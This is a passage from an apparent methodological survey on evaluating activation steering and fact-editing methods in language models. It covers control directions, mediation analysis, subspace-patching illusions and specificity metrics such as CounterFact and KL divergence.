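If a steering vector has a larger effect than random directions of equal strength, that rules out general disturbance as the explanation, but the vector can still control something other than the behaviour it is named after. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a certain setting. They built vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

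Gao and colleagues reassigned the answer letters in five ways. In one reassignment, steering still favoured the letter that had originally stood for the target answer, by 3.00 on a log-probability scale, and slightly disfavoured the target answer itself (−0.33). Both figures are differences from the effect of random directions of equal length. The letter had the larger effect in all five reassignments, so steering's apparent control over meaning came largely from its effect on letters.

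Sign-flipping can't expose this kind of shortcut, because swapping the labels in a pair also swaps their letters. The sycophancy vector has the same problem, since the desired answer in every pair began with "No". Reassigning the letters but keeping the same questions, as Gao and colleagues did, distinguishes an intervention that controls the letter of the answer from one that controls its meaning.

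Another useful control is a vector that works for a different task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with scrambled examples and used steering to restore the task. They expressed each effect as a share of the effect of copying in activations at all the remaining layers from a prompt with correct examples.

In Llama, a vector for translating English into Spanish had an effect of 0.82, while four controls of equal length ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In Qwen, a vector for putting verbs into the past tense had an effect of 0.54, and a random direction had 0.18. That comparison alone would suggest that the vector was specific, but a vector from another task and two directions built from the correct and scrambled prompts all had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. The success of the two prompt-based directions is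 unsurprising because they contain information about the intended task, but the other task's vector was not designed to contain any and still had a larger effect than the past-tense vector.

The closest rival is often a behaviour that competes with the target. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They steered three models as they answered moral dilemmas and scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. Specificity is the average advantage of the matching vector over the competing one:

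specificity = ½ [(K with Kantian vector − K with utilitarian vector) + (U with utilitarian vector − U with Kantian vector)]

K and U are the two framework scores. Any change that both vectors cause equally cancels out, including drift and a general increase in moral reasoning.

In the main experiment, specificity was below the equivalence margin of 1/12 for every recipe and strength in all three models. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical answers differed from the unsteered ones, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. Instructing the models to use one framework did produce a difference in the scores, which shows that the scores could detect one.

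Both vectors came from comparing an instruction to use a named framework with a neutral instruction, so they mostly represent a request to use some ethical framework. Only 5 to 8 per cent of their squared length distinguishes one framework from the other. On the development dilemmas, three of the vectors had met a standard that included outperforming random directions, yet their specificity was near zero.

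As a further positive control, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone with the same method. These vectors reached the margin in every model when scaled to twice their natural length. The method can therefore produce specific vectors when the competing behaviours have less in common.

### Choosing the controls

Luo and colleagues set out six steps for comparing a vector with its controls.

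1. Fix the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the target κ in advance.
2. Choose every direction's strength on the neutral prompts alone.
3. Record each control's cosine with the vector and plot effect against cosine.
4. For controls built from the same examples, such as sign-flipped ones, report A and the spread of cosines.
5. Report the change in score, the comparison with controls, the effect of reversing the vector and the change in accuracy separately, for each model and layer.
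6. Before drawing a negative conclusion, plant directions of known alignment and report the weakest one that the test detects.

They require steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a positive claim, and steps 4 and 6 for a negative one. In practice, a negative claim also needs steps 1 and 2, because a badly matched control can make any vector look no different from the control.

The table lists additional controls for specific rival explanations. A positive claim here means the intervention changed the behaviour because of its intended content, and a negative claim means it did no more than a control would.

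| Control | Question it answers | For a positive claim | For a negative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random directions matched on KL** | Would any disturbance of this strength do the same? | Needed | Needed |
| **Directions in the main subspace** | Would a disturbance along the model's usual directions of variation do the same? | Useful | Useful |
| **Sign-flipped labels** | Does the effect depend on consistent labels? | Useful | Useful, but only with the spread of cosines |
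| **Reversed vector** | Does the effect change sign with the direction? | Needed | Useful, since a clear reversal contradicts the claim |
| **Vector for a competing behaviour** | Is the effect specific to the named behaviour? | Needed if close rivals exist | Needed if the claim is that two vectors are interchangeable |
| **Planted direction or known working vector** | Could the test have detected an effect? | Useful | Needed |

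## Testing whether the effect runs through the intended mechanism

An intervention can outperform every control of equal strength and still not work as its designers intended. For example, a vector meant to make a model more confident in its answers might reduce sycophancy either by raising the model's confidence or by making it ignore the user. The mediator is the internal quantity through which an intervention is supposed to act, and mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through it.

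### Direct and indirect effects

Let X be the steering strength, M the mediator and Y the behaviour. The simplest analysis fits two equations:

M = aX + error

Y = c′X + bM + error

Here a is the change in the mediator per unit of steering, and b is the change in behaviour per unit of the mediator. The product ab is the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator. The direct effect, c′, is the effect through every other route. If both relationships are linear, the total effect is c = c′ + ab.

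An intervention's total effect can be zero even when its effects through the intended mechanism and through other routes are both large. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users on 60 per cent of questions, and its internal confidence in its own answers averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A steering vector raises this confidence to 0.7, which lowers agreement by 10 percentage points. But it also makes the model friendlier, which raises agreement by 10 points, so agreement stays at 60 per cent.

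| Run | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | 0.5 | 60% |
| **Steering** | 0.7 | 60% |
| **Steering, with confidence held at 0.5** | 0.5 | 70% |
| **No steering, with confidence set to 0.7** | 0.7 | 50% |

In this example, a is 0.2 and b is −50 points, so the indirect effect is −10 points and the direct effect is +10. These cancel, so the vector appears to have done nothing if you look only at the first two runs. Doubling the strength wouldn't help, because both effects would double and still cancel. The team should instead remove the part of the vector that makes the model friendlier.

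A mediator can also change without affecting behaviour. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) describes steering a model towards the concept "music", which raised the proportion of music-related internal features from 0 to 14.74 per cent, although the text never mentioned music. Adding a music vector to the activations will tend to raise music-related features whether or not later layers use them, so this measurement may be little more than a check that the intervention was delivered. The result therefore doesn't have to mean that two paths cancelled.

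#### The assumptions

The experimenter decides when to steer, so no outside factor can cause both the steering and the behaviour. But outside factors can still bias the estimate of b, the mediator's effect on the behaviour. If hard questions make a model both less confident and more likely to agree with the user, confidence will appear to affect agreement even if it doesn't. The regression is also misleading if steering changes something else, such as the coherence of the text, that affects both the mediator and the behaviour.

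The mediator must also come before the behaviour, and the evaluator must measure the two separately. Multiplying a by b assumes that the mediator has the same effect on behaviour with and without steering.

With a language model, an engineer can often set the mediator directly, as in the last two rows of the table, instead of estimating b from a regression. This avoids the assumptions about outside causes, but it assumes that the edit sets the mediator and changes nothing else.

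### Steering confidence in Gemma 3 27B

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used mediation analysis to study when a model declines to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, "5", for abstaining. The experiment had four steps.

1. Among the questions that the model answered correctly, they compared its probability for its best answer with its probability for abstaining.
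2. They averaged the activations for 25 questions with a wide gap and subtracted the average for 25 with a narrow gap. The result was their high-confidence vector.
3. They scaled the vector to 3 per cent of the typical activation length and multiplied it by strengths from 0.5 to 2, in both directions.
4. They steered the model on 500 new questions, at layers 30 to 40.

The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0 per cent when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

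They then tested two mediators. The confidence shift is the change in the model's highest probability for any of the four answers, minus the change in its probability for abstaining. The policy shift measures whether the model's decision rule changed. To calculate it, they fitted two curves, one with steering and one without, that predict abstention from the model's confidence in its best answer. They then took the difference between the curves at each question's confidence level.

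| Path | Steering to mediator (a) | Mediator to abstention (b) | Effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence shift** | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| **Policy shift** | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| **Direct effect** | – | – | −0.32 | – |
| **Total effect** | – | – | −0.82 | – |

The effects are in log-odds, so a total of −0.82 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 0.44. The value of 56.6 looks large because one unit of policy shift means a change in the predicted probability of abstaining from 0 to 100 per cent.

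The two indirect effects come to 93.3 per cent of the total effect and the direct effect to 39 per cent, so the three parts add up to more than the total (−1.09 instead of −0.82). Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the logistic model they used for a yes-or-no outcome. In such a model, adding a variable that helps predict the outcome usually changes the other coefficients, even if it is unrelated to the other predictors. The confidence shift accounts for about 50 per cent of the combined −1.09, the policy shift for 20 and the direct effect for 29.

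A more serious problem is that the confidence shift is almost the same thing as the outcome. The model chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever "5" was more probable than every answer. The confidence shift is the change in the gap between "5" and the answers, so anything that made the model abstain less often would have to produce a confidence shift, whatever the mechanism. For example, a vector that only made the model less likely to write the number 5 would also appear to work through confidence.

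Elsewhere, the study avoids this problem by using unsteered models' confidence on a version of the questions without the fifth option to predict when they would abstain. It also found that when GPT-4o was told to abstain below a set confidence threshold, its confidence measured with the fifth option present already reflected the decision to abstain or answer. Steering Gemma on the four-option version would be a better test of the mechanism, because a vector that only affected the number 5 should then leave confidence unchanged.

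Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether question difficulty could explain the result. After they adjusted for difficulty, the confidence shift accounted for 71.0 per cent of the total effect. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't address the overlap between the mediator and the outcome.

### A direction found before training

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* tests a mediator by changing it directly. Two kinds of training had improved grounding: DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and fine-tuning on conflicting examples. The researchers asked whether these gains came from new machinery or from something already in the starting model.

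Before any training, they took Qwen2.5-1.5B's average activation when it followed the prompt and subtracted its average when it followed memory. They then added this direction to the starting model's activations and subtracted it from the trained models' activations. The table shows the share of facts on which each model followed the prompt, both with this direction and with a random direction of equal length.

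| Model | Change | Grounding direction | Random direction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | Added, strength 20 | 56.9% | 46.0% | +10.9 |
| **After DPO** | Subtracted, strength 50 | 42.5% | 70.1% | −27.6 |
| **After fine-tuning on conflicts** | Subtracted, strength 50 | 26.7% | 67.2% | −40.5 |

The trained models still depend on the direction, but the results don't show that the gains in particular depend on it. Without steering, the starting model followed the prompt on 46.7 per cent of its facts. Subtracting the direction left the fine-tuned model well below that rate, although the two models' sets of facts differ slightly. Subtracting the same amount from the starting model would show how much of the fall is unrelated to training.

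The subtracted vector was also large, about half as long as a typical activation. In the DPO model, about half of the fall came from the increase in undecided answers described earlier, and the rest came from the model answering from memory again.

Adding the direction to the starting model gives separate evidence. At strength 20, the largest that passed all the study's checks for side effects, steering recovered 35 per cent of DPO's gain on the same 137 facts:

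(56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) = 0.35

This is 14 more facts, compared with 40 for DPO. Recovery was 40 per cent at strength 30, but the KL divergence was 0.170, above the limit of 0.1. A prompt designed to make the model follow the text reached 55.5 per cent, a recovery of 30 per cent by the same formula. The prompt did almost as well without any edit to the activations, so recovering part of a gain doesn't show that two methods share a mechanism.

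#### Switching off attention heads

The researchers also switched off the model's 336 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, one at a time. They listed the eight that most affected whether the model relied on the prompt or its memory, then did the same for each of six trained versions. Each trained version shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, whereas two random sets of eight would share 0.19 heads on average.

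Some heads might matter for almost any task, so the researchers ran the same search on a task that required recalling facts from memory. The top eight heads for the two tasks did not overlap. Removing the eight conflict heads lowered the model's preference for the expected answer, measured in log-odds, by 6.76 on the conflict task and 0.35 on the recall task. Removing the eight recall heads lowered it by 6.79 on the recall task and 1.90 on the conflict task.

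These controls show that the conflict heads are fairly specific to the task, but not that training improved grounding through them. A version trained with GRPO, which barely changed grounding, shared all eight heads with the starting model, as would a copy of that model with no further training. The overlap is evidence that training preserved these heads, but evidence about the gains has to come from the steering experiments.

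One of the study's negative results shows why a proposed mechanism needs its own controls. A different method identified late components that seemed to write the grounding signal. Removing them reduced the signal by 0.174, but removing random sets of components reduced it by 0.141 on average (standard deviation 0.108). Removing the eight conflict heads reduced it by 0.638, more than removing any of the 100 random sets did.

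A test can also fail because it intervenes at the wrong layer. In a Llama model trained with DPO, subtracting the direction at layer 15 cut grounding by 19.6 points, but subtracting it at layer 21 cut grounding by only 1.8.

### When an edit creates its own path

Setting the mediator directly can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that can occur in subspace patching, where researchers replace only one direction in a model's activations. The edit changes the answer as expected, but through a path the model doesn't normally use.

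One example is a tiny network that copies its input. An input of x produces three internal values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

With an input of 1, the internal values are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the part of its activation along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the matching part from the run on 5. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives

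(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the signal, but the third value is still 1. The patch switched on the dormant value through the difference between the inputs in the disconnected value.

#### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. After a sentence that introduces Mary and John, the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". It does this using a signal about which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, the method from the RAVEL comparison, to find one direction carrying this signal inside a feed-forward layer known to contribute little to the task, and another in the model's main activation at the same depth.

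To check for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that can't affect later components. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its internal dimensions have no effect on the output. In the table, a fall of 100 per cent means that the model no longer gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one, and a larger fall means that the wrong name scores higher.

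| What they replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole feed-forward layer** | −8% | 0.0% |
| **Direction in the feed-forward layer** | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| **Readable part of that direction** | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| **Direction in the main activation** | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| **Readable part of that direction** | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward layer, but very little of the effect of the direction in the main activation. Replacing the whole feed-forward layer also had no useful effect, which is a warning sign when replacing one direction within it has a large effect.

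This result could also mean that the layer contains two paths that do carry the signal but normally cancel, like confidence and friendliness in the earlier example, and that the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues show that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible because their results suggest that such pairs would have to exist in many layers.

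#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" and argued that the patches reveal facts about how a network represents information. They applied the check to the third value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they removed the unreadable part, the patch gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a genuine direction.

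That calculation leaves the readable part at its shortened length. It gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, which would therefore look better than the genuine one. If the readable part is rescaled to length one, as the original definition of a patch requires, both directions give 5. The check therefore can't distinguish them in this network, because the network has a single output and so only one readable direction. Makelov and colleagues also say the labels "genuine" and "illusory" are artificial here, since rotating the internal values makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. GPT-2's feed-forward layer has many readable directions, so the example is weak evidence about the results there.

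The reply's objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. Only 4.2 per cent of answers flipped, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find the signal. They also point out that the other measure can show a fall of about 50 per cent when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, which doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended that measure, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one can matter without flipping the answer alone.

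In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction is likely to overfit and should be tested on new examples, which is a useful rule for any proposed mediator.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues found that patching a direction in the main activation flipped 70 per cent of answers, while patching one in the feed-forward layer flipped 4 per cent. The lesson for evaluators is to patch the whole component as well as the direction, and to be cautious if only the direction has an effect.

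### Does steering recreate the model's natural state?

A steering vector could work by putting the model into the state it normally reaches when performing a task. Shih and colleagues tested this on the prompts with scrambled examples by comparing the steering vector with the model's own activation from a prompt with correct examples. Each effect is again a share of the effect of copying in the natural activations at every remaining layer.

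| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering vector at full size** | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| **Steering vector at natural size** | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| **Natural activation copied at one layer** | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The full-size steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the natural size, the effect almost disappeared. Copying the natural activation at the same layer also had almost no effect. Steering at these layers therefore doesn't work by recreating the natural state.

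The choice of layer may explain part of this. The vectors came from attention heads several layers after the layer where the researchers added them. The model may not normally have worked out the task by that earlier layer, so the copied activation would contain little information about it. The copy also replaced the activation at only the last token, leaving the scrambled examples in place at all the earlier ones. The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

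In the equal-length controls, only Llama responded selectively to the vector for its task. That selective response doesn't show that the vector recreated a natural state, because Llama's natural-size edits failed too.

Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. The model had evidently not turned the vector into a lasting state of its own.

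#### An edit that the model computes with

The same study includes a successful change to an internal state. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed this bit inside the activation for a written state but left the visible text unchanged.

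If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the new value. It did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's prediction usually changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one answer.

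A single move would not have been enough to distinguish this edit from ordinary steering. In the first version of the puzzle, a steering vector produced the desired next state in 64.3 per cent of new cases, but only 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that holds the bit. Similar success rates can therefore come from very different changes at the point of the edit. This doesn't prove that the two edits worked differently, because later layers might still have converted the rest of the vector into a change in the bit.

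### Looking for the concept inside the vector

Another approach is to check whether a steering vector contains the model's own representation of the concept. Many sparse autoencoder features have labels. If a vector for "the Golden Gate Bridge" works through that concept, we might expect its largest features to include one for the bridge.

Shukla tested this for 950 concepts in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most but were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. Vectors calculated directly from activations seemed to match the autoencoder's features better, but the features they matched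 were mostly for formatting and syntax.

This is good evidence that a vector can strongly affect behaviour without matching a labelled feature. It is weaker evidence that the vectors failed to represent their concepts, because the autoencoder may be a poor tool for reading them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that steering vectors differ from the activations autoencoders are trained on. The vectors also contain negative amounts of some features, which an autoencoder can't represent.

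The match may also depend on the kind of feature. Some features respond to a concept in the input, while others make the model write about it. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the second kind is better for steering. A vector could therefore work through a feature of the second kind and still fail to match the feature labelled with the concept. Running the test on vectors built from known features plus some noise would show how often it recovers a feature that is present.

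### When mediation is worth the cost

Mediation analysis is mainly useful for explaining a result and deciding what to try next. It doesn't change a verdict of null or off-target, which depends only on behaviour.

| Mediator | Target behaviour | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | Unchanged | The vector doesn't affect the intended mechanism | Rebuild the vector or try another layer |
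| **Changed** | Unchanged | The mediator doesn't drive the behaviour, another path cancels it, or the behaviour had no room to change | Set the mediator directly, without the vector |
| **Unchanged** | Changed | The effect takes another route, or the measure of the mediator is poor | Look for side effects and stop claiming the intended mechanism |
| **Changed** | Changed | The intended mechanism, or two separate effects of the same vector | Steer while holding the mediator at its original value |

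The analysis is most useful when a vector passes its delivery checks but the target doesn't change, because the cases in the first two rows need different fixes. It is also necessary for any claim about mechanism, such as the claim that a model abstains less because it is more confident. Such a claim matters in practice if developers expect the intervention to work in situations they haven't tested.

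Testing the mechanism isn't worthwhile when the evaluator can't measure the mediator separately from the behaviour, because the result will look like mediation whatever happened, as it could have in the confidence study. It is also premature if the study is too small to estimate the total effect, since splitting an uncertain effect into parts adds more uncertainty. A developer who only needs to know how a model will behave on familiar kinds of prompts will usually learn more from additional test items and a wider panel.

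A behavioural test can sometimes answer part of the question with less work. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) built vectors for the same concepts from English questions, French questions and multiple-choice questions, then compared their effects on a common task. Vectors built from the same sort of attention heads as those in the study by Shih and colleagues had larger effects than vectors built from a different selection of heads, but their effects varied more with the format of the source questions. A vector that works only when it is built from one format probably depends on that format, and an evaluator can find this out without further analysis of the model's internals.

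## Specificity measures for edited facts

Fact editing has its own standard scores for efficacy and specificity. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the most common ones, along with CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false facts to write into a model. The facts are false so that the model is unlikely to give the new answer before the edit.

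### Efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores

One edit in the CounterFact benchmark changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The table shows how the benchmark scores such an edit. P is the probability that the edited model assigns to a word as the next word.

| Score | Example prompt | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficacy** | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | P(English) > P(French) |
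| **Paraphrase** | The native language of Danielle Darrieux is | P(English) > P(French) |
| **Neighbourhood** | The native language of Montesquieu is | P(French) > P(English) |

Each score is the percentage of prompts that pass. The paraphrase score measures generalisation, or whether the edit still works when the wording changes. The neighbourhood score measures specificity, using prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true. Each edit has two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts.

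All three scores compare only two words. An edit passes the efficacy test if "English" has a probability of 2 per cent and "French" 1 per cent, even if the model would write a different word.

An unedited model sometimes assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, so it doesn't score 0, 0 and 100. Before editing, GPT-2 XL scores 22.2 for efficacy, 24.7 for paraphrases and 78.1 for neighbours.

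#### The harmonic mean

Meng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the efficacy (E), paraphrase (P) and neighbourhood (N) scores to get a headline score (S), as AxBench does with its three marks. The table shows this calculation for an invented edit and for results from Meng and colleagues' paper.

| Model | E | P | N | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 XL, unedited** | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
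| **Invented edit** | 60 | 50 | 16 | 30.3 |
| **GPT-J, unedited** | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| **GPT-J, fine-tuned on the new fact** | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |

The unedited GPT-2 XL and the invented edit both score about 30, although the edit changed many of its targets and most of their neighbours. The same thing happens in practice. On GPT-J, fine-tuning succeeded on every edited prompt but gave the wrong answer on nearly 90 per cent of the neighbours, and its headline score is only two points above the unedited model's.

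A model ruined by editing can score far higher than the unedited model. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied all 20,877 edits in their version of CounterFact to Llama-3-8B, one after another. With MEMIT, a common editing method, the model's performance on general language tests dropped to near zero within the first few thousand edits. Its final CounterFact scores were 51.0, 51.0 and 49.1, with a harmonic mean of about 50. The unedited model scored 7.2, 9.4 and 89.8, with a harmonic mean of about 12.

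The wrecked model's efficacy and neighbourhood scores add up to 100, as they would if the model always preferred the same word of each pair, whatever the prompt. Scores near 50 are a warning sign of collapse, as they are in two-option sycophancy tests.

### Spillover that the original benchmark missed

Meng and colleagues' own method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one feed-forward layer as a memory. It finds the activation that represents the subject and calculates what the layer should output to produce the new answer. It then changes the layer's weights so that this activation produces that output, while disturbing the layer's response to other inputs as little as possible. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100.0 for efficacy, 96.4 for paraphrase and 75.4 for neighbourhood, with a harmonic mean of 89.2. The neighbourhood score was less than three points below the unedited model's, so the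 edits looked highly specific.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that much of the spillover from an edit appears only when the prompt mentions the edited subject. After they used ROME to make a smaller GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre in the prompt made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

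The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the new fact in front of every neighbourhood prompt, so the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English before it names Montesquieu's. The table shows the percentage of neighbourhood prompts that passed. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
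|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| **Constrained fine-tuning** | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| **ROME** | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| **MEMIT** | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+, probably because having "English" in the prompt makes a model more likely to output it. The fair comparison is therefore with the unedited model on the same prompts. By that measure, ROME lowered GPT-2 XL's score by 2 points on the original benchmark and 38 points on CounterFact+.

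The ranking also reversed. Constrained fine-tuning was now the most specific method, perhaps partly because it changes less. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, it passed only 48.7 per cent of the paraphrase prompts, about half of ROME's figure.

#### Changes that don't flip the answer

A right-or-wrong score changes only if the wrong word becomes more probable than the right one. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "French" for Montesquieu from 0.60 to 0.30, raises "English" from 0.05 to 0.25, and raises all other words together from 0.35 to 0.45. The prompt is scored as correct both before and after the edit, but the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.25 (counting the other words as one), which is a substantial change.

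KL divergence also reflects changes in the probability of words that the benchmark doesn't compare. In the Louvre example, the edit made both "Rome" and "Vatican" more likely, but comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" can't detect the change in "Vatican".

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured the average KL divergence between the unedited and edited models on neighbourhood prompts. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it was about 22 times as high on CounterFact+, which adds a sentence to each prompt, as on the original prompts. For constrained fine-tuning, it was only a third higher. Both models receive the same prompt, so this measure accounts for the added sentence's effect on the unedited model.

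The published divergences can be used to compare methods but not studies. ROME's value on CounterFact+ is 0.000033, although the average gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong words went from +0.08 to −0.38. A shift that large requires a divergence of at least 0.1. The code probably averaged the terms over the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing them.

### The 2026 critique of reference answers

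Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that specificity tests shouldn't use reference answers. They asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset common in editing studies, and found three problems.

- **The model often doesn't know the reference answer.** Only about 33 per cent of its replies agreed with the dataset, according to a model judge. On the other questions, the test can't show whether an edit preserved what the model believed.
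- **The same answer can take many forms.** Even when the reply agreed with the reference, it matched the exact words only 0.5 per cent of the time. A model that says "MIT" fails if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
- **Some words are easy to guess from the ones before.** A more lenient score gives the model the start of the reference answer and checks whether it predicts each next token. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely whatever the question. On this score the model got 40.6 per cent when it knew the answer and 37.6 per cent when it didn't.

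Meng and colleagues noticed that specificity scores on ZsRE were insensitive. They attributed this to the test questions, which are about unrelated facts, whereas spillover is most likely on similar subjects.

#### Loosening the constraint

The critique's main experiment checks whether specificity scores respond when an editing method becomes less careful. MEMIT chooses a change to the weights, Δ, that minimises

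Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

W is the original weight matrix, kᵢ is the layer's input for an edited fact, and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new answer. The inputs kⱼ come from other text, so the second sum measures how much the edit changes the layer's output on that text. A larger λ limits this change more strongly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits at once in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and varied λ by a factor of 10,000. The table shows the percentage of neighbourhood prompts on which the output exactly matched the reference, the old answer was more likely than the new one, and the most likely next token stayed the same. It also shows the KL divergence from the unedited model.

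| λ | Exact match | Old answer more likely | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| **1,500,000** | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| **150,000** | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| **15,000 (usual value)** | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| **1,500** | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| **150** | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

At the usual setting, the score that compares the old and new answers fell by only 1.6 points, although the most likely next token changed on 23 per cent of the prompts. The exact-match score is an even worse measure of specificity, because the unedited model scores lowest on it in the table.

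The comparison of two answers responded more to the constraint on other models. Between no editing and the loosest constraint, its score fell by 9.4 points on GPT-2 XL and 17.3 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it ranked the settings almost perfectly. The finding that it hardly responds to the constraint therefore applies mainly to Llama.

#### Comparing the model with itself

Liu, Xu and colleagues propose comparing each edited model with its unedited version, which needs no reference answers. One measure is the KL divergence at the end of the question. The other, which is easier to interpret, is the overlap between the k most likely next tokens before and after the edit:

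overlap = (number of tokens in both top-k lists) / k

With k = 1, this is the last column of the table. A larger k also counts changes among the less likely tokens.

They then ranked ten editing methods by specificity on CounterFact and ZsRE. If specificity is a stable property of a method, the two rankings should be similar. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.97 for overlap at k = 1 and 0.75 for KL divergence, but only 0.28 and −0.09 for the two kinds of score based on reference answers.

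The new measures use only the first token of the answer, so they miss changes later in a reply. They also treat every change alike, so switching from "MIT" to "Massachusetts" counts as damage. A user who cares only whether the answer is right may reasonably prefer a score that ignores such changes. The measures track the constraint closely, but this is weaker evidence for them than it seems, since the constraint also measures how much the model has changed.

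Overlap measures, like any specificity measure, also give high scores to an edit that does nothing. On CounterFact, WISE had the highest overlap (97.7 per cent at k = 1) but raised efficacy only from 7.6 to 18.0 per cent.

### Under-editing and over-editing

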